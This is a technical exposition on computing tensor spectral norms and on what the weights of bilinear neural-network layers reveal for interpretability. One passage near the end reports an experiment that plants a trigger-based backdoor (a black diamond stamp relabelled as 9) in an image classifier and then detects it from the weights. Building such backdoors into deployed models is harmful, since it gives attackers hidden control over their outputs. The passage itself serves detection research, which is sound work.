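For a relative error ε, the grid needs roughly (π²(ℓ − 1)/(8ε))^((ℓ−1)/2) vectors. At 1% error this is about 250 vectors for ℓ = 3, 7,100 for ℓ = 4 and 400 million for ℓ = 7. For fixed ℓ the method is an FPTAS. These are the running times in seconds for random ℓ×50×50 tensors, by guaranteed error:

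| ℓ | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 2.37 | 15.4 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 98.8 | 3,100 |
| 5 | 47 | 2,200 | – |
| 6 | 395 | – | – |
| 7 | 7,000 | – | – |

A dash marks a run that needed more than a million grid vectors or more than ten hours. At 1% error, going from ℓ = 4 to ℓ = 5 multiplied the running time by 22. Going from 10×10 to 50×50 slices at ℓ = 4 multiplied it by 42, while increasing the number of entries 25-fold. Hu and colleagues consider sum-of-squares methods impossible for general nonsymmetric tensors once ℓ + m + n reaches about 20.

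The actual errors were smaller than the guarantees. On 4×10×10 tensors with known norms, a grid of 219,661 vectors guaranteed an error of at most 0.1%, and the measured error was 0.028%. The grid's vectors are concentrated near the poles of the sphere, and uniformly random vectors did better once the error fell below about 0.3%, though they lack the guarantee.

The theorem extends to tensors of any fixed order if all but the two largest dimensions are fixed. Once three dimensions can grow, the problem is NP-hard.

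### Small multilinear rank

A tensor with three long sides may use only a few directions along each of them. Its multilinear rank is the triple (r₁, r₂, r₃) of the ranks of its three flattenings, one for each index. The singular value decomposition of the first flattening gives a matrix U with r₁ orthonormal columns, and the other two give V and W in the same way. Then

T(u, v, w) = C(Uᵀu, Vᵀv, Wᵀw),

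where the core C is an r₁×r₂×r₃ array. Its entry in position (a, b, c) is the value of T at the a-th column of U, the b-th column of V and the c-th column of W.

The core has the same spectral norm as T. Since Uᵀu is never longer than u, and likewise for v and w, ‖T‖ ≤ ‖C‖. Every unit vector a with r₁ coordinates equals Uᵀ(Ua), and Ua also has length 1, so ‖C‖ ≤ ‖T‖. A 1000×1000×1000 tensor of multilinear rank (3, 3, 3) therefore has the same norm as its 3×3×3 core, and the grid method computes that norm to 1% error in a fraction of a second. The polynomial-time theorem requires only one of the three ranks to be small, because compressing one index gives a tensor with a short side.

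A sum of r products of vectors a_i, b_i and c_i has rank at most r in every flattening, since the first index involves only the span of a₁, …, a_r, and the other two behave similarly. For fixed r, its spectral norm is therefore computable in polynomial time. Computing the smallest possible number of products is NP-hard, but the algorithm doesn't need to find the products, because the ranks of the flattenings can be computed with linear algebra.

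Noise usually gives every flattening full rank. In that case we can keep the r largest singular values of one flattening and discard the rest. Let T_r be the part we keep and σ the largest discarded singular value. For any v and w, the vector T(·, v, w) splits into a piece from T_r and a perpendicular piece of length at most σ‖v‖‖w‖. Hence

‖T_r‖ ≤ ‖T‖ ≤ √(‖T_r‖² + σ²).

If ‖T_r‖ = 2 and σ = 0.5, the norm lies between 2 and 2.07. The method fails when the singular values decay slowly. For example, they are all about equal for a Gaussian tensor and for the clique array E flattened along its edge index.

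### Orthogonal decompositions

Some tensors T are sums of terms λ_i x_i⊗y_i⊗z_i with positive coefficients λ_i, where the x_i are orthonormal, as are the y_i and the z_i. Every matrix has such a decomposition, its singular value decomposition, but few tensors do.

If a tensor has an orthogonal decomposition Σ λ_i x_i⊗y_i⊗z_i, its spectral norm is the largest coefficient, λ_max. The tensor takes the value λ_i at (x_i, y_i, z_i), so the norm is at least λ_max. If we merge the first two indices, the products x_i⊗y_i are also orthonormal, so the sum is a singular value decomposition of the flattened matrix, and that matrix has norm λ_max. The norm of a flattening is never smaller than the tensor's spectral norm, so the two are equal. We can therefore find the spectral norm by computing the norm of the flattened matrix, even if we don't know the decomposition.

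Hu and colleagues, who built their test tensors this way, don't need full orthogonality. The z_i must be orthonormal, but for each pair of terms it is enough for either the x vectors or the y vectors to be perpendicular.

This weaker condition covers every quadratic map whose output matrices B_k commute with one another. Commuting symmetric matrices share an orthonormal basis of eigenvectors q₁, …, q_n. Let c_a be the vector that lists the eigenvalue of each B_k at q_a. Then

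B(x, x) = Σ (q_a · x)² c_a.

For a unit vector x, the weights (q_a · x)² add up to 1, so the output is a weighted average of the vectors c_a. This average is never longer than the longest c_a, so the norm is the largest ‖c_a‖. For the map (x₁² + x₂², x₁² − x₂²), the vectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the norm is √2.

For a symmetric order-3 tensor, commuting slices also show that a full orthogonal decomposition exists:

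1. If T is the sum of the terms λ_a q_a⊗q_a⊗q_a, every matrix M_w that comes from fixing one vector w is Σ λ_a(q_a · w) q_a q_aᵀ. All these matrices commute.
2. If the slices commute, then in their shared eigenbasis T(q_a, q_b, w) = 0 for every w whenever a ≠ b.
3. Because T is symmetric, the same holds for any two of its three positions. Only the entries T(q_a, q_a, q_a) can differ from 0, and they are the coefficients λ_a.

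To test whether a tensor T has an orthogonal decomposition, we can pick a random w, compute the eigenvectors of M_w and rewrite T in that basis. If T has one, then with probability 1 all off-diagonal entries are 0.

If those entries are small but not 0, they make up the error tensor E. In the form x³ + 0.8y³ + 0.3x²y, for example, the last term's tensor has the entry 0.1 in three positions and a flattening norm of 0.141. The first two terms together have norm 1, and the whole form equals 1 at (1, 0), so its norm lies between 1 and 1.141. The true value is about 1.016.

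The terms themselves may also be slightly off perpendicular. Suppose that there are r of them, built from unit vectors, and that any two vectors in the same list have an inner product of at most μ in absolute value. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

|T(u, v, w)| ≤ λ_max · √(Σ (x_i · u)²) · √(Σ (y_i · v)²),

and each sum is at most 1 + (r − 1)μ for unit vectors. So the norm is at most λ_max(1 + (r − 1)μ). With ten terms and μ = 0.01 the largest coefficient is at most 9% too small, but with a thousand terms the bound is eleven times λ_max.

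### Few variables and a high degree

A form f of degree d in two variables has only d + 1 coefficients, and its norm is easy to compute for any d. Along the unit circle, the derivative of f is x·∂f/∂y − y·∂f/∂x, which is also a form of degree d. Its zeros are the roots of a polynomial in y/x of degree at most d, possibly together with the direction x = 0. An algorithm can find these zeros and compare the values of f there. For x³ + 0.8y³, the derivative is xy(2.4y − 3x), which is 0 on the two axes and at y/x = 1.25, the valley between the two peaks.

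In physics, such forms with complex variables represent states of d identical two-level particles. Friedland and Wang (2016), in *The geometric measure of entanglement of symmetric d-qubits is computable*, proved that the norm of these forms is also computable in polynomial time. They conjectured the same for most symmetric tensors with any fixed number n of variables. Their 2018 paper gives an algorithm for fixed n that finds the stationary points by solving a system of polynomial equations, using on the order of d^(cn) arithmetic steps for some constant c.

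Friedland gave a simpler method in 2025. It takes all vectors whose coordinates are multiples of 1/(nm) between −1 and 1, except the zero vector, and rescales them to length 1. Every unit vector x lies within 1/m of some vector y on this list. Replacing x with y in one position of T changes the value by at most ‖T‖/m, and there are d positions. The largest value L on the list therefore satisfies

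L ≤ ‖T‖ ≤ L/(1 − d/m).

If m is about d(1 + ε)/ε, the upper bound is at most (1 + ε)L. The list has (2nm + 1)ⁿ − 1 vectors. For three variables and ε = 0.1, that is about 8 million vectors at degree 3 and 8 billion at degree 30. Friedland uses linear programming to derive a similar result for the nuclear norm.

These methods depend on the tensor being symmetric and n being fixed. Without symmetry, an order-d tensor with two values for each index has 2^d entries, so reading them takes time exponential in d. The running time also grows very quickly with n. Friedland and Wang estimate that their algorithm takes at least 3^(n²) steps on the quartic forms from the clique problem, whereas checking every set of vertices takes about 2ⁿ.

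If a form in many variables depends almost entirely on a few of them, we can compute the norm of the part in those few variables and bound the rest by its Frobenius norm. Small errors in choosing the important directions matter more when the degree d is high, because moving the best input by a distance δ can change the value by as much as dδ‖T‖.

### Nonnegative entries

By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a matrix with nonnegative entries has an eigenvector with nonnegative coordinates for its largest eigenvalue. If the matrix doesn't split into separate blocks, this is the only such eigenvector up to scaling. The theorem extends to tensors, but on a different sphere from the Euclidean one.

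*Perron-Frobenius theorem for nonnegative multilinear forms and extensions* (Friedland, Gaubert and Han, 2009) considers multilinear forms of order d with nonnegative entries, where each vector lies on an ℓ^p sphere. If p is at least d and the tensor is weakly irreducible, the equations for a stationary point have exactly one positive solution. A tensor is weakly irreducible if its associated graph is connected. This graph has a vertex for every value of every index, and an edge between two vertices if some positive entry uses both. Under a further condition that rules out cycling, a power method converges to the solution at a geometric rate. The theorem covers the ℓ³ sphere for order 3, and the paper gives numerical examples in which uniqueness fails for smaller p.

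The reason is easiest to see for a symmetric order-3 tensor. The ℓ³ power method replaces each coordinate x_k with the square root of T(x, x, ·)_k. Take two positive vectors x and y for which every ratio y_k/x_k lies between a and b. The corresponding ratios for T(x, x, ·) and T(y, y, ·) lie between a² and b², and the square root brings them back between a and b. So a step never widens the range of these ratios. The Euclidean method has no square root, so small differences can grow at every step.

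For example, the form x³ + y³ + 0.3x²y + 0.3xy² has a single positive ℓ³-eigenvector, with x = y and eigenvalue 1.3. It has three positive ℓ²-eigenvectors. The one with x = y has eigenvalue 0.919 and is a local minimum of the form on the unit circle, while the two near the axes have eigenvalue 1.02, which is the spectral norm.

A positive ℓ³-eigenvector x is also a certificate that its eigenvalue λ is the maximum of T(y, y, y) on the ℓ³ sphere. For any nonnegative y, the product of the ratios y_i/x_i, y_j/x_j and y_k/x_k is at most the average of their cubes. Multiplying by t_ijk x_i x_j x_k and summing gives T(y, y, y) ≤ λ Σ y_i³. Since Σ y_i³ is at most 1 on the Euclidean unit sphere, λ is an upper bound on the spectral norm. The bound can be too large by a factor of up to √n, and x₁x₂x₃ attains this factor, with λ = 1/3 and a norm of 0.192.

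For nonnegative tensors, computing the Euclidean norm exactly is still NP-hard, because the clique tensors have no negative entries, but approximating it is easier. *Weak Decoupling, Polynomial Folds, and Approximate Optimization over the Sphere* (Bhattiprolu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2016) gives algorithms that run in time n^(O(q)) for a chosen number q. For forms of degree d with nonnegative coefficients, they approximate the norm within a factor of order (n/q)^(d/4 − 1/2), which is √(n/q) for quartic forms. The exponent is half the one for arbitrary forms. The algorithms only compute top eigenvectors of many n×n matrices. The paper also constructs nonnegative quartic forms on which a low-level sum-of-squares relaxation is off by a factor of about n^(1/6).

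If every variable in a nonnegative form occurs only with even exponents, as in the quartic clique form, substituting s_i = x_i² turns computing the spectral norm into maximizing a polynomial over the simplex. That problem has a PTAS for every fixed degree, so there is also one for the spectral norm of these forms.

If flipping the signs of some coordinates removes all the negative entries, the tensor can be treated as nonnegative, because flips leave the norm unchanged. Gaussian elimination can determine whether such flips exist by solving a system of linear equations modulo 2, with one equation for each nonzero entry. Otherwise, we can write T = P − N, where P and N have no negative entries, and ‖T‖ differs from ‖P‖ by at most ‖N‖. If every negative entry of an n×n×n tensor has absolute value at most δ, then ‖N‖ is at most δn^(3/2). For a tensor of random signs, ‖P‖ and ‖N‖ are each about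 n^(3/2)/2, while ‖T‖ is of order √n, so the split gives no useful bound.

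## What can be read from the weights of a single bilinear layer?

A bilinear layer is a neural network layer that computes a quadratic map, so its largest output norm on the unit ball is the spectral norm of an order-3 tensor. The weights determine this number, but computing it is NP-hard. Questions about a single output direction are much easier because they reduce to finding the eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix. Researchers have used those eigenvalues and their eigenvectors to find out what trained layers compute.

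### The layer and its interaction tensor

A standard layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a fixed nonlinear function to each entry, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. A bilinear layer has no such function. It multiplies the input x by two matrices, multiplies the two results entry by entry (written ⊙), and applies a third matrix:

B(x, x) = D(Wx ⊙ Vx).

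For n inputs, r hidden units and m outputs, W and V are r×n matrices and D is m×r. The h-th hidden unit computes the product (w_h · x)(v_h · x), where w_h and v_h are the h-th rows of W and V. The k-th output is therefore a quadratic form, with coefficients

b_kij = Σ_h D_kh w_hi v_hj.

This m×n×n array is the layer's interaction tensor. The entry b_kij is the weight of x_i x_j in output k. As with any quadratic map, we have to symmetrise the slices for the spectral norm to equal the largest output length for unit inputs. For a hidden unit that computes x₁x₂, symmetrising lowers the norm from 1 to 1/2.

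A bilinear layer with n inputs can compute any quadratic map if it has one hidden unit for each pair of inputs i ≤ j. That takes n(n + 1)/2 units, or 131,328 for 512 inputs. Practical layers have far fewer, typically about four times the number of inputs.

Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, proposed these layers for mechanistic interpretability, the effort to work out from a network's internals what it computes. Layers with a function like ReLU hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard language model, and that function makes them hard to analyse, because the effect of one part of the input depends on all the other parts at once. In a bilinear layer, this effect splits into pairs. If the input is a₁d₁ + a₂d₂, for two directions d₁ and d₂, the output is

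a₁² B(d₁, d₁) + 2a₁a₂ B(d₁, d₂) + a₂² B(d₂, d₂),

where B is the symmetrised tensor. With more directions, the output is still a sum over pairs. Sharkey hoped that this would eventually let researchers compare the internal structure of different models and draw conclusions about a model's behaviour without running it.

The proposal is only useful if networks with bilinear layers perform well. In language models, they seem to perform only slightly worse than standard alternatives. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained models with about 30 million parameters on TinyStories, a dataset of short children's stories. A model with SwiGLU layers, which pass one of the two factors through a smooth activation function, reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% less training. With the same computing time, the two models'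 losses were 1.336 and 1.337.

In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs (2026) trained larger language models, with 500 million parameters. The variant with bilinear layers needed about 4% more data to match the standard model's loss. Because of several caveats, Riggs estimates that the true difference is between 15% worse and 10% better.

Small image classifiers lose more accuracy when a bilinear layer replaces ReLU. In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) trained one-layer networks on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. The bilinear network reached 83.8% accuracy, and the ReLU network reached 85.7%.

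### The eigenvectors of one output direction

Choose a vector y in the output space. The output in this direction is the quadratic form of the symmetric matrix B_y, the sum of the slices with weights y_k. If B_y has eigenvalues λ_i and orthonormal eigenvectors q_i, then

y · B(x, x) = Σ λ_i (q_i · x)².

No term mixes two eigenvectors, so each one contributes separately to the output. For example, the output √2·x₁x₂ has eigenvalues 0.707 and −0.707, with eigenvectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. It equals 0.707 times the difference between the squares of (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2. Because the terms are squared, an input and its negative give the same output.

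Pearce and colleagues apply this method to trained networks. It requires choosing an output direction y. In an image classifier, the natural choices are the directions of the class scores. If no meaningful directions are available, they flatten the tensor to an m×n² matrix and use its left singular vectors.

Their first experiments used a network with one bilinear layer, trained on MNIST handwritten digits. For each digit, only a few eigenvalues were far from zero. The top eigenvectors looked like a typical example of the digit or one of its strokes. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors matched its horizontal top stroke at two positions, and the next two matched its bottom part. The top eigenvectors were similar across separate training runs, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9.

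A few eigenvectors also account for most of the network's accuracy. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, an earlier version of this work, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) kept only the ten eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues for each digit and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy.

Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on a task from a public challenge whose answer was already known. The classifier had to label an image True if it was similar to a secret target image or to the target's negative. Earlier researchers had recovered this rule from a standard network, but they needed the training data and a hint. When Pearce and colleagues decomposed the bilinear network's True output minus its False output, they found one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector showed the target image. This was a favourable case, because the rule is close to a single squared inner product,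 which is exactly what one eigenvector computes.

The eigenvectors can also reveal weaknesses. Networks trained without added noise had eigenvectors with large entries at the edge of the image, where pixels are almost always blank. Without running the network or optimizing anything, Pearce and colleagues used these entries to build masks that made the network misclassify images when added to them.

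In language models, Pearce and colleagues took the output directions from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that describe a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. One feature in a six-layer TinyStories model was active after negations such as "not" and raised the probability of positive words such as "good". Its matrix had two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, and those two terms alone had a 0.66 correlation with the feature's activity. They say that they cherry-picked this example.

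They also measured how well a few eigenvectors predict a feature's activity in that model and in two larger ones, with 162 and 335 million parameters. On inputs where the feature was active, a single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65. With two eigenvectors, most features had a correlation above 0.75. The result depends heavily on the autoencoder. Training it 16 times longer raised the average correlation with two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error barely changed.

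Later work has extended the method in several directions:

- Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, add an activation function that levels off for large inputs. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 86.2%. The most important eigenvectors stayed almost the same, with cosine similarities above 0.95. However, the layer is no longer exactly quadratic, so its eigenvalues no longer give exact bounds on its outputs.
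- Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, study how the matrix of one output direction changes during training. In their idealized model, its singular components evolve independently, so training can remove one without disturbing the others. The proof assumes that the learned matrix already has the same singular vectors as the target matrix.
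- *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) uses quadratic features to describe the activity inside language models and finds that many of them need more than one eigenvector.

This is still a small field. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, counts only three substantive works on tensor methods for interpretability.

### Questions with fast, exact answers

On the unit sphere, the output in a direction y lies between the smallest and the largest eigenvalue of B_y, and it reaches both. On the unit ball, the range is the same, extended if necessary to include 0, the output at x = 0. These limits hold for every input in the ball, whereas a correlation measured on data describes typical inputs.

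The same argument bounds the error from discarding eigenvectors. If every discarded eigenvalue has absolute value at most δ, the output in direction y changes by at most δ anywhere on the unit ball. Pearce and colleagues suggest that, by measuring the weights that an explanation leaves out, "we could plausibly prove bounds on a layer's outputs". For one output direction, the largest absolute value among the discarded eigenvalues is such a bound, and it equals the maximum error on the unit ball.

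**Biases.** Many layers add constants b and c, called biases, before multiplying:

(Wx + b) ⊙ (Vx + c) = Wx ⊙ Vx + (c ⊙ Wx + b ⊙ Vx) + b ⊙ c.

The output in one direction then has the form f(x) = xᵀQx + g · x + c₀. A linear term also appears in a transformer without biases, because a transformer adds the layer's input to its output. Maximizing f over the unit ball is called the trust-region problem. It can have several local maxima with different values, but a polynomial-time algorithm still solves it.

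For example, a hidden unit that computes x₁(x₁ + 0.2) has a peak of 1.2 at x₁ = 1 and a lower peak of 0.8 at x₁ = −1. The following test tells them apart. A point x of length 1 is a global maximum exactly when there is a number μ ≥ 0 such that

2(μI − Q)x = g and μI − Q has no negative eigenvalue.

These conditions are sufficient because f(z) − μ‖z‖² is then concave in z with zero gradient at z = x, so x maximizes it. Every z in the ball therefore satisfies f(z) ≤ f(x) + μ(‖z‖² − 1) ≤ f(x). In the example, x₁ = 1 gives μ = 1.1, and μI − Q has the eigenvalue 0.1 in the first coordinate. At x₁ = −1 the first equation requires μ = 0.9, which makes that eigenvalue −0.1, so the test fails.

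We find the maximum by bisecting on μ, above the largest eigenvalue of Q, until the solution x = ½(μI − Q)⁻¹g has length 1. This works because x gets shorter as μ grows. If no such μ exists, the maximum is either inside the ball, where μ = 0, or at μ equal to the largest eigenvalue, where adding a multiple of a corresponding eigenvector brings x to length 1.

Pearce and colleagues instead handle biases by appending the constant 1 to the input, which makes the form homogeneous again, and decomposing the larger matrix. This decomposition is useful for finding patterns, but its eigenvalues don't give the form's exact maximum and minimum over the ball. In the example, the larger matrix has top eigenvalue 1.01. The extended input has squared length up to 2, so the bound is 2.02, while the true maximum is 1.2.

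A classifier chooses the class with the highest score. The margin between classes a and b is the difference between their scores, which is the output in a single direction, with matrix B_a − B_b. The largest and smallest eigenvalues of this matrix give the largest lead of each class over the other. Comparing every pair of k classes takes k(k − 1)/2 matrix problems, which is 45 for ten digits. For the 4,096 tokens in the vocabulary of Pearce and colleagues' TinyStories models, it is about 8.4 million, a large but still polynomial computation.

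We can also check whether a small change to an image x₀ can change its label. For a change z of length at most ε, the lead of class a over class b is

zᵀQz + 2x₀ᵀQz + x₀ᵀQx₀, with Q = B_a − B_b.

Minimizing this is another trust-region problem. If the network assigns class a to x₀, solving the problem for each of the other k − 1 classes shows whether any change of length ε can alter the label. An adversarial mask can show that some change alters the label, but not that none does.

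These results depend on restricting the input to a Euclidean ball. If each input can instead vary between 0 and 1, as the pixels of an image do, maximizing even one output direction is NP-hard. For example, a layer can have one hidden unit for each edge (i, j) of a graph, computing (x_i − x_j)², and output the sum of these units. The sum is convex, so it reaches its maximum at a point where every x_i is 0 or 1. There it equals the number of edges between the vertices set to 0 and those set to 1. The maximum is therefore the size of the graph's largest cut, which is NP-hard to compute.

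### The length of the whole output

The largest output length on the unit ball is the largest ‖B_y‖ over all unit vectors y. This maximum is over infinitely many directions, whereas the largest score of a classifier with k classes involves only k directions and its margins only k(k − 1)/2.

The edge map from the clique reduction is itself a bilinear layer with one hidden unit per edge. For an edge between vertices i and j, let the row of W be the i-th coordinate vector and the row of V the j-th, and let D be the identity matrix. The outputs are then the products x_i x_j over the edges, and the largest output length is

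√((1 − 1/ω(G))/2).

All the weights are 0 or 1 and, as with the symmetric tensor S, a rational threshold with few digits separates the values for neighbouring clique numbers. It follows directly from the clique reduction that deciding whether a bilinear layer's output can reach a given length is NP-hard, though no paper on bilinear layers appears to state this.

The problem stays NP-hard for layers with the usual neural network shapes, where there are as many inputs as hidden units and outputs, because we can add vertices without edges to the graph. This adds inputs that no hidden unit uses and leaves the clique number unchanged. Since bilinear layers can compute any quadratic map, the other hardness results for quadratic maps also apply to them, including the one that rules out constant-factor approximation under the exponential time hypothesis.

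The same problem arises when we replace a layer with a simpler one. The difference between two bilinear layers is a bilinear layer that contains the hidden units of both. Its spectral norm is the largest error that the replacement can cause on the unit ball. We can compute this largest error exactly for one output direction, but for the whole output we generally have to use an upper bound instead.

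### A triangle with an extra edge

The graph with a triangle on the vertices 1, 2 and 3 and an extra edge from 3 to 4 shows how far apart the answers can be. Its edge map, with the factor √2 as before, is the bilinear layer

E(x, x) = √2 · (x₁x₂, x₁x₃, x₂x₃, x₃x₄),

and its largest output length is √(2/3) ≈ 0.816.

Eigenvector analysis gives the same eigenvalues, ±0.707, for all four outputs, and each top eigenvector puts equal weight on the two ends of its edge. So each output can reach 0.707, but at a different input. The whole output vector is longest at (1, 1, 1, 0)/√3, where three of the outputs are only 0.471 and the last is 0.

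The square root of the sum of the squares of the four results, √(4 · 1/2) ≈ 1.414, is an upper bound on the largest length. It is exact only if all four outputs peak at the same input. The four results alone show only that the largest length lies between 0.707 and 1.414.

Other output directions give better lower bounds. The direction (1, 1, 1, 1)/2, which weights all edges equally, has a largest eigenvalue of 0.767. The direction (1, 1, 1, 0)/√3 gives 0.816, the exact answer, but choosing it requires knowing which edges form the largest clique.

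Flattening the tensor gives two different upper bounds:

- With the outputs as rows and pairs of inputs as columns, all the singular values are 1, as for every edge map. This is the matrix that Pearce and colleagues use when they have no output directions. Here the singular values are equal, so the decomposition doesn't single out any output direction.
- With one input index as the rows, each row belongs to a vertex, and its squared length is half the number of edges at that vertex. Vertex 3 has three edges, so the bound is √(3/2) ≈ 1.225. A star with three edges gives the same bound, although its largest clique is a single edge.

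For this small graph, a sum of squares proves the exact value. With s_i = x_i²,

(2/3)‖x‖⁴ − ‖E(x, x)‖² = (1/3)[(s₁ + s₄ − s₂)² + (s₁ + s₄ − s₃)² + (s₂ − s₃)²] + 2x₂²x₄².

The right side is never negative, so the output is never longer than √(2/3) on the unit ball. The results compare as follows:

| Quantity computed from the weights | Value | Relation to the largest output length |
|---|---|---|
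| Largest eigenvalue of a single output | 0.707 | lower bound |
| Largest eigenvalue of the direction (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 | 0.767 | lower bound |
| Sum of squares, level 2 | 0.816 | exact |
| Flattening, outputs against pairs of inputs | 1 | upper bound |
| Flattening, one input against the rest | 1.225 | upper bound |
| Root of the sum of squared slice norms | 1.414 | upper bound |
| Spectral norm of the tensor before symmetrising | 1.414 | upper bound |

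### Averages are easy

The average output over random inputs, unlike the maximum, has a simple formula. If the coordinates of x are independent standard Gaussians, the average of ‖B(x, x)‖² is

Σ_k (2‖B_k‖_F² + (tr B_k)²),

where tr B_k is the sum of the diagonal entries of the symmetrised slice B_k. For the edge map of a graph with e edges, this equals 2e. Dividing by the average of ‖x‖⁴, which is n(n + 2), gives the average squared output length on the unit sphere. For the triangle with the extra edge it is 8/24 = 1/3. The cycle of length four also has four vertices and four edges, so it has the same average, but its largest output length is 0.707 instead of 0.816.

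*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) uses averages of this kind to compare two networks by their weights. It gives a formula that computes, without any data, the cosine similarity between the two networks' outputs, averaged over Gaussian inputs. The similarity equals 1 exactly when one network's function is a positive multiple of the other's.

They tested the measure on a network with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a special input triggers. They trained a one-layer bilinear network on SVHN and stamped a small black diamond on 10% of the training images, which they labelled as the digit 9. The network classified 96% of stamped images as 9, while its accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%.

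To see how clearly each measure detected the change, they compared versions of the network saved before and after the backdoor training. The score is the average similarity within each group minus the average similarity between the groups:

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Cosine similarity of the weight matrices | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, all outputs | 0.24 |
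| Tensor similarity, output for the digit 9 | 0.43 |
| Outputs on stamped images | 0.62 |

The outputs on stamped images gave the clearest signal, but that test requires knowing the trigger. The tensor measure detected the change without using the trigger, and also showed which output had changed.

A small average difference between two layers doesn't guarantee a small difference on every input. By the formula above, the average squared difference over Gaussian inputs is at least 2‖Δ‖_F², where Δ is the difference between the symmetrised tensors. The spectral norm of Δ is at most ‖Δ‖_F, so the largest squared difference on the unit ball is at most half the average. But Gaussian inputs have length about √n, and the squared output grows with the fourth power of the input's length. For inputs of length √n, the bound is n²/2 times the average, or about 131,000 times the average when n = 512.

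### Few outputs or few hidden units

The polynomial-time theorem for tensors with one short side applies to layers with a fixed number of outputs. The grid method is fast for three outputs, but with ten it must solve about 5 × 10¹³ matrix problems to guarantee an error of at most 1%, and 1.6 billion even for 10%.

With ten outputs, other measures of output size take much less computation to maximize. The sum of the absolute values of the outputs is the largest value of y · B(x, x) over vectors y whose entries are all 1 or −1. The matrices for y and −y differ only in sign, so solving 2⁹ = 512 eigenvalue problems gives the sum's exact maximum over the unit ball. This maximum is between 1 and √10 times the largest output length.

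A layer with few hidden units is also easy, even if it has many outputs. All its outputs lie in the span of D's r columns, so compressing the output index leaves a layer with at most r outputs and the same largest output length. For a single hidden unit with vectors w and v and output column d, there is even a formula:

the largest output length = ‖d‖ · (‖w‖‖v‖ + |w · v|)/2.

Summing this value over the hidden units gives another upper bound on the whole layer, usually a loose one. In the worked example, each of the four units contributes 0.707, so the bound is 2.83, about three and a half times the true value.

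## What changes when polynomial layers are stacked?

The eigenvalues of a matrix give the range of any one output of a single bilinear layer. With a second layer, each output instead becomes a quartic form, and maximizing a quartic form on the unit sphere is NP-hard.

### Degree and size

The outputs of a bilinear layer are quadratic forms in its inputs. If those inputs are forms of degree k in x, the outputs have degree 2k. So L stacked bilinear layers compute forms of degree 2^L, which is 4 for two layers, 8 for three and 4,096 for twelve.

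A map of degree 2^L with many outputs has a tensor of order 2^L + 1. At width 768, a common size for small language models, the tensor for two layers has 768⁵ ≈ 2.7 × 10¹⁴ entries, which take up about a petabyte. The tensor for three layers has 768⁹ ≈ 9 × 10²⁵ entries. Symmetry helps only a little, since a single quartic output in 768 variables still has 14.6 billion independent coefficients.

The weights describe the same map using far fewer numbers. With 3,072 hidden units, each layer has three 3,072 × 768 matrices, so two layers have about 14 million weights. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues describe the stack as a tree of small tensors, with identical copies within each layer. The order of the full tensor grows exponentially with depth, while the number of weights grows linearly. Researchers therefore keep the network as a composition of layers and look for quantities they can compute without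 multiplying the layers out.

### One output is enough for hardness

Let the first layer be the edge map from the clique reduction without its factor √2, so that it outputs the product u_i u_j for each edge of a graph G. The second layer squares each of these products, adds up the squares and doubles the sum. The network's single output is the quartic clique form

f(u) = 2 Σ u_i² u_j²,

whose maximum on the unit ball is 1 − 1/ω(G). All the weights are 0, 1 or 2, and the thresholds 1 − 1/l are rational. Deciding whether one output of a two-layer network reaches a given value is therefore NP-hard, and proving that it stays below the value is coNP-hard.

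Margins between classes become hard too. In a one-layer classifier, class a can beat class b on some input exactly when the matrix B_a − B_b has a positive eigenvalue. In a two-layer classifier, the difference between the scores can be

2 Σ u_i² u_j² − (1 − 1/l)‖u‖⁴,

which is positive for some u exactly when G has a clique larger than l. The size of the input doesn't matter here, because rescaling u never changes the sign. So it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-layer classifier ever prefers one class to another.

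Approximating the maximum of one output of a two-layer network is no easier than approximating the norm of a single layer with many outputs. If the first layer computes any quadratic map B and the second adds up the squares of its outputs, the maximum is the square of B's norm. An efficient algorithm that approximated this maximum within a constant factor for every two-layer network would therefore also approximate the norm of every quadratic map within a constant factor, which the exponential time hypothesis rules out.

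### Multiplying layer norms

The simplest upper bound for a stack uses one number for each layer. Let N₁ and N₂ be the largest output lengths of the two layers on their unit balls. The first layer's output z has length at most N₁‖x‖², and the second layer's output has length at most N₂‖z‖². The network's output is therefore never longer than

N₂ · N₁² · ‖x‖⁴.

For L layers the exponents double at each step down, so the bound is N_L · N_{L−1}² ⋯ N₁ raised to the power 2^(L−1).

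Each N is the spectral norm of an order-3 tensor, which is NP-hard to compute in general, so in practice we have to use upper bounds. The doubling exponents amplify the errors in these bounds. If every layer's bound is 10% too large, the product is too large by a factor of 1.1⁷ ≈ 1.9 for three layers and 1.1⁶³ ≈ 400 for six.

Even exact layer norms can give a loose bound on the whole network. Suppose the first layer outputs (x₁x₂, x₁x₂) and the second outputs z₁² − z₂², so the network is identically zero. On unit inputs, the first layer's output has length at most √2 · 1/2 = 1/√2, and the second layer has norm 1, so the product bound is 1 · (1/√2)² = 1/2. The bound allows for first-layer outputs in any direction, but here the output is always a multiple of (1, 1), where the second layer is zero.

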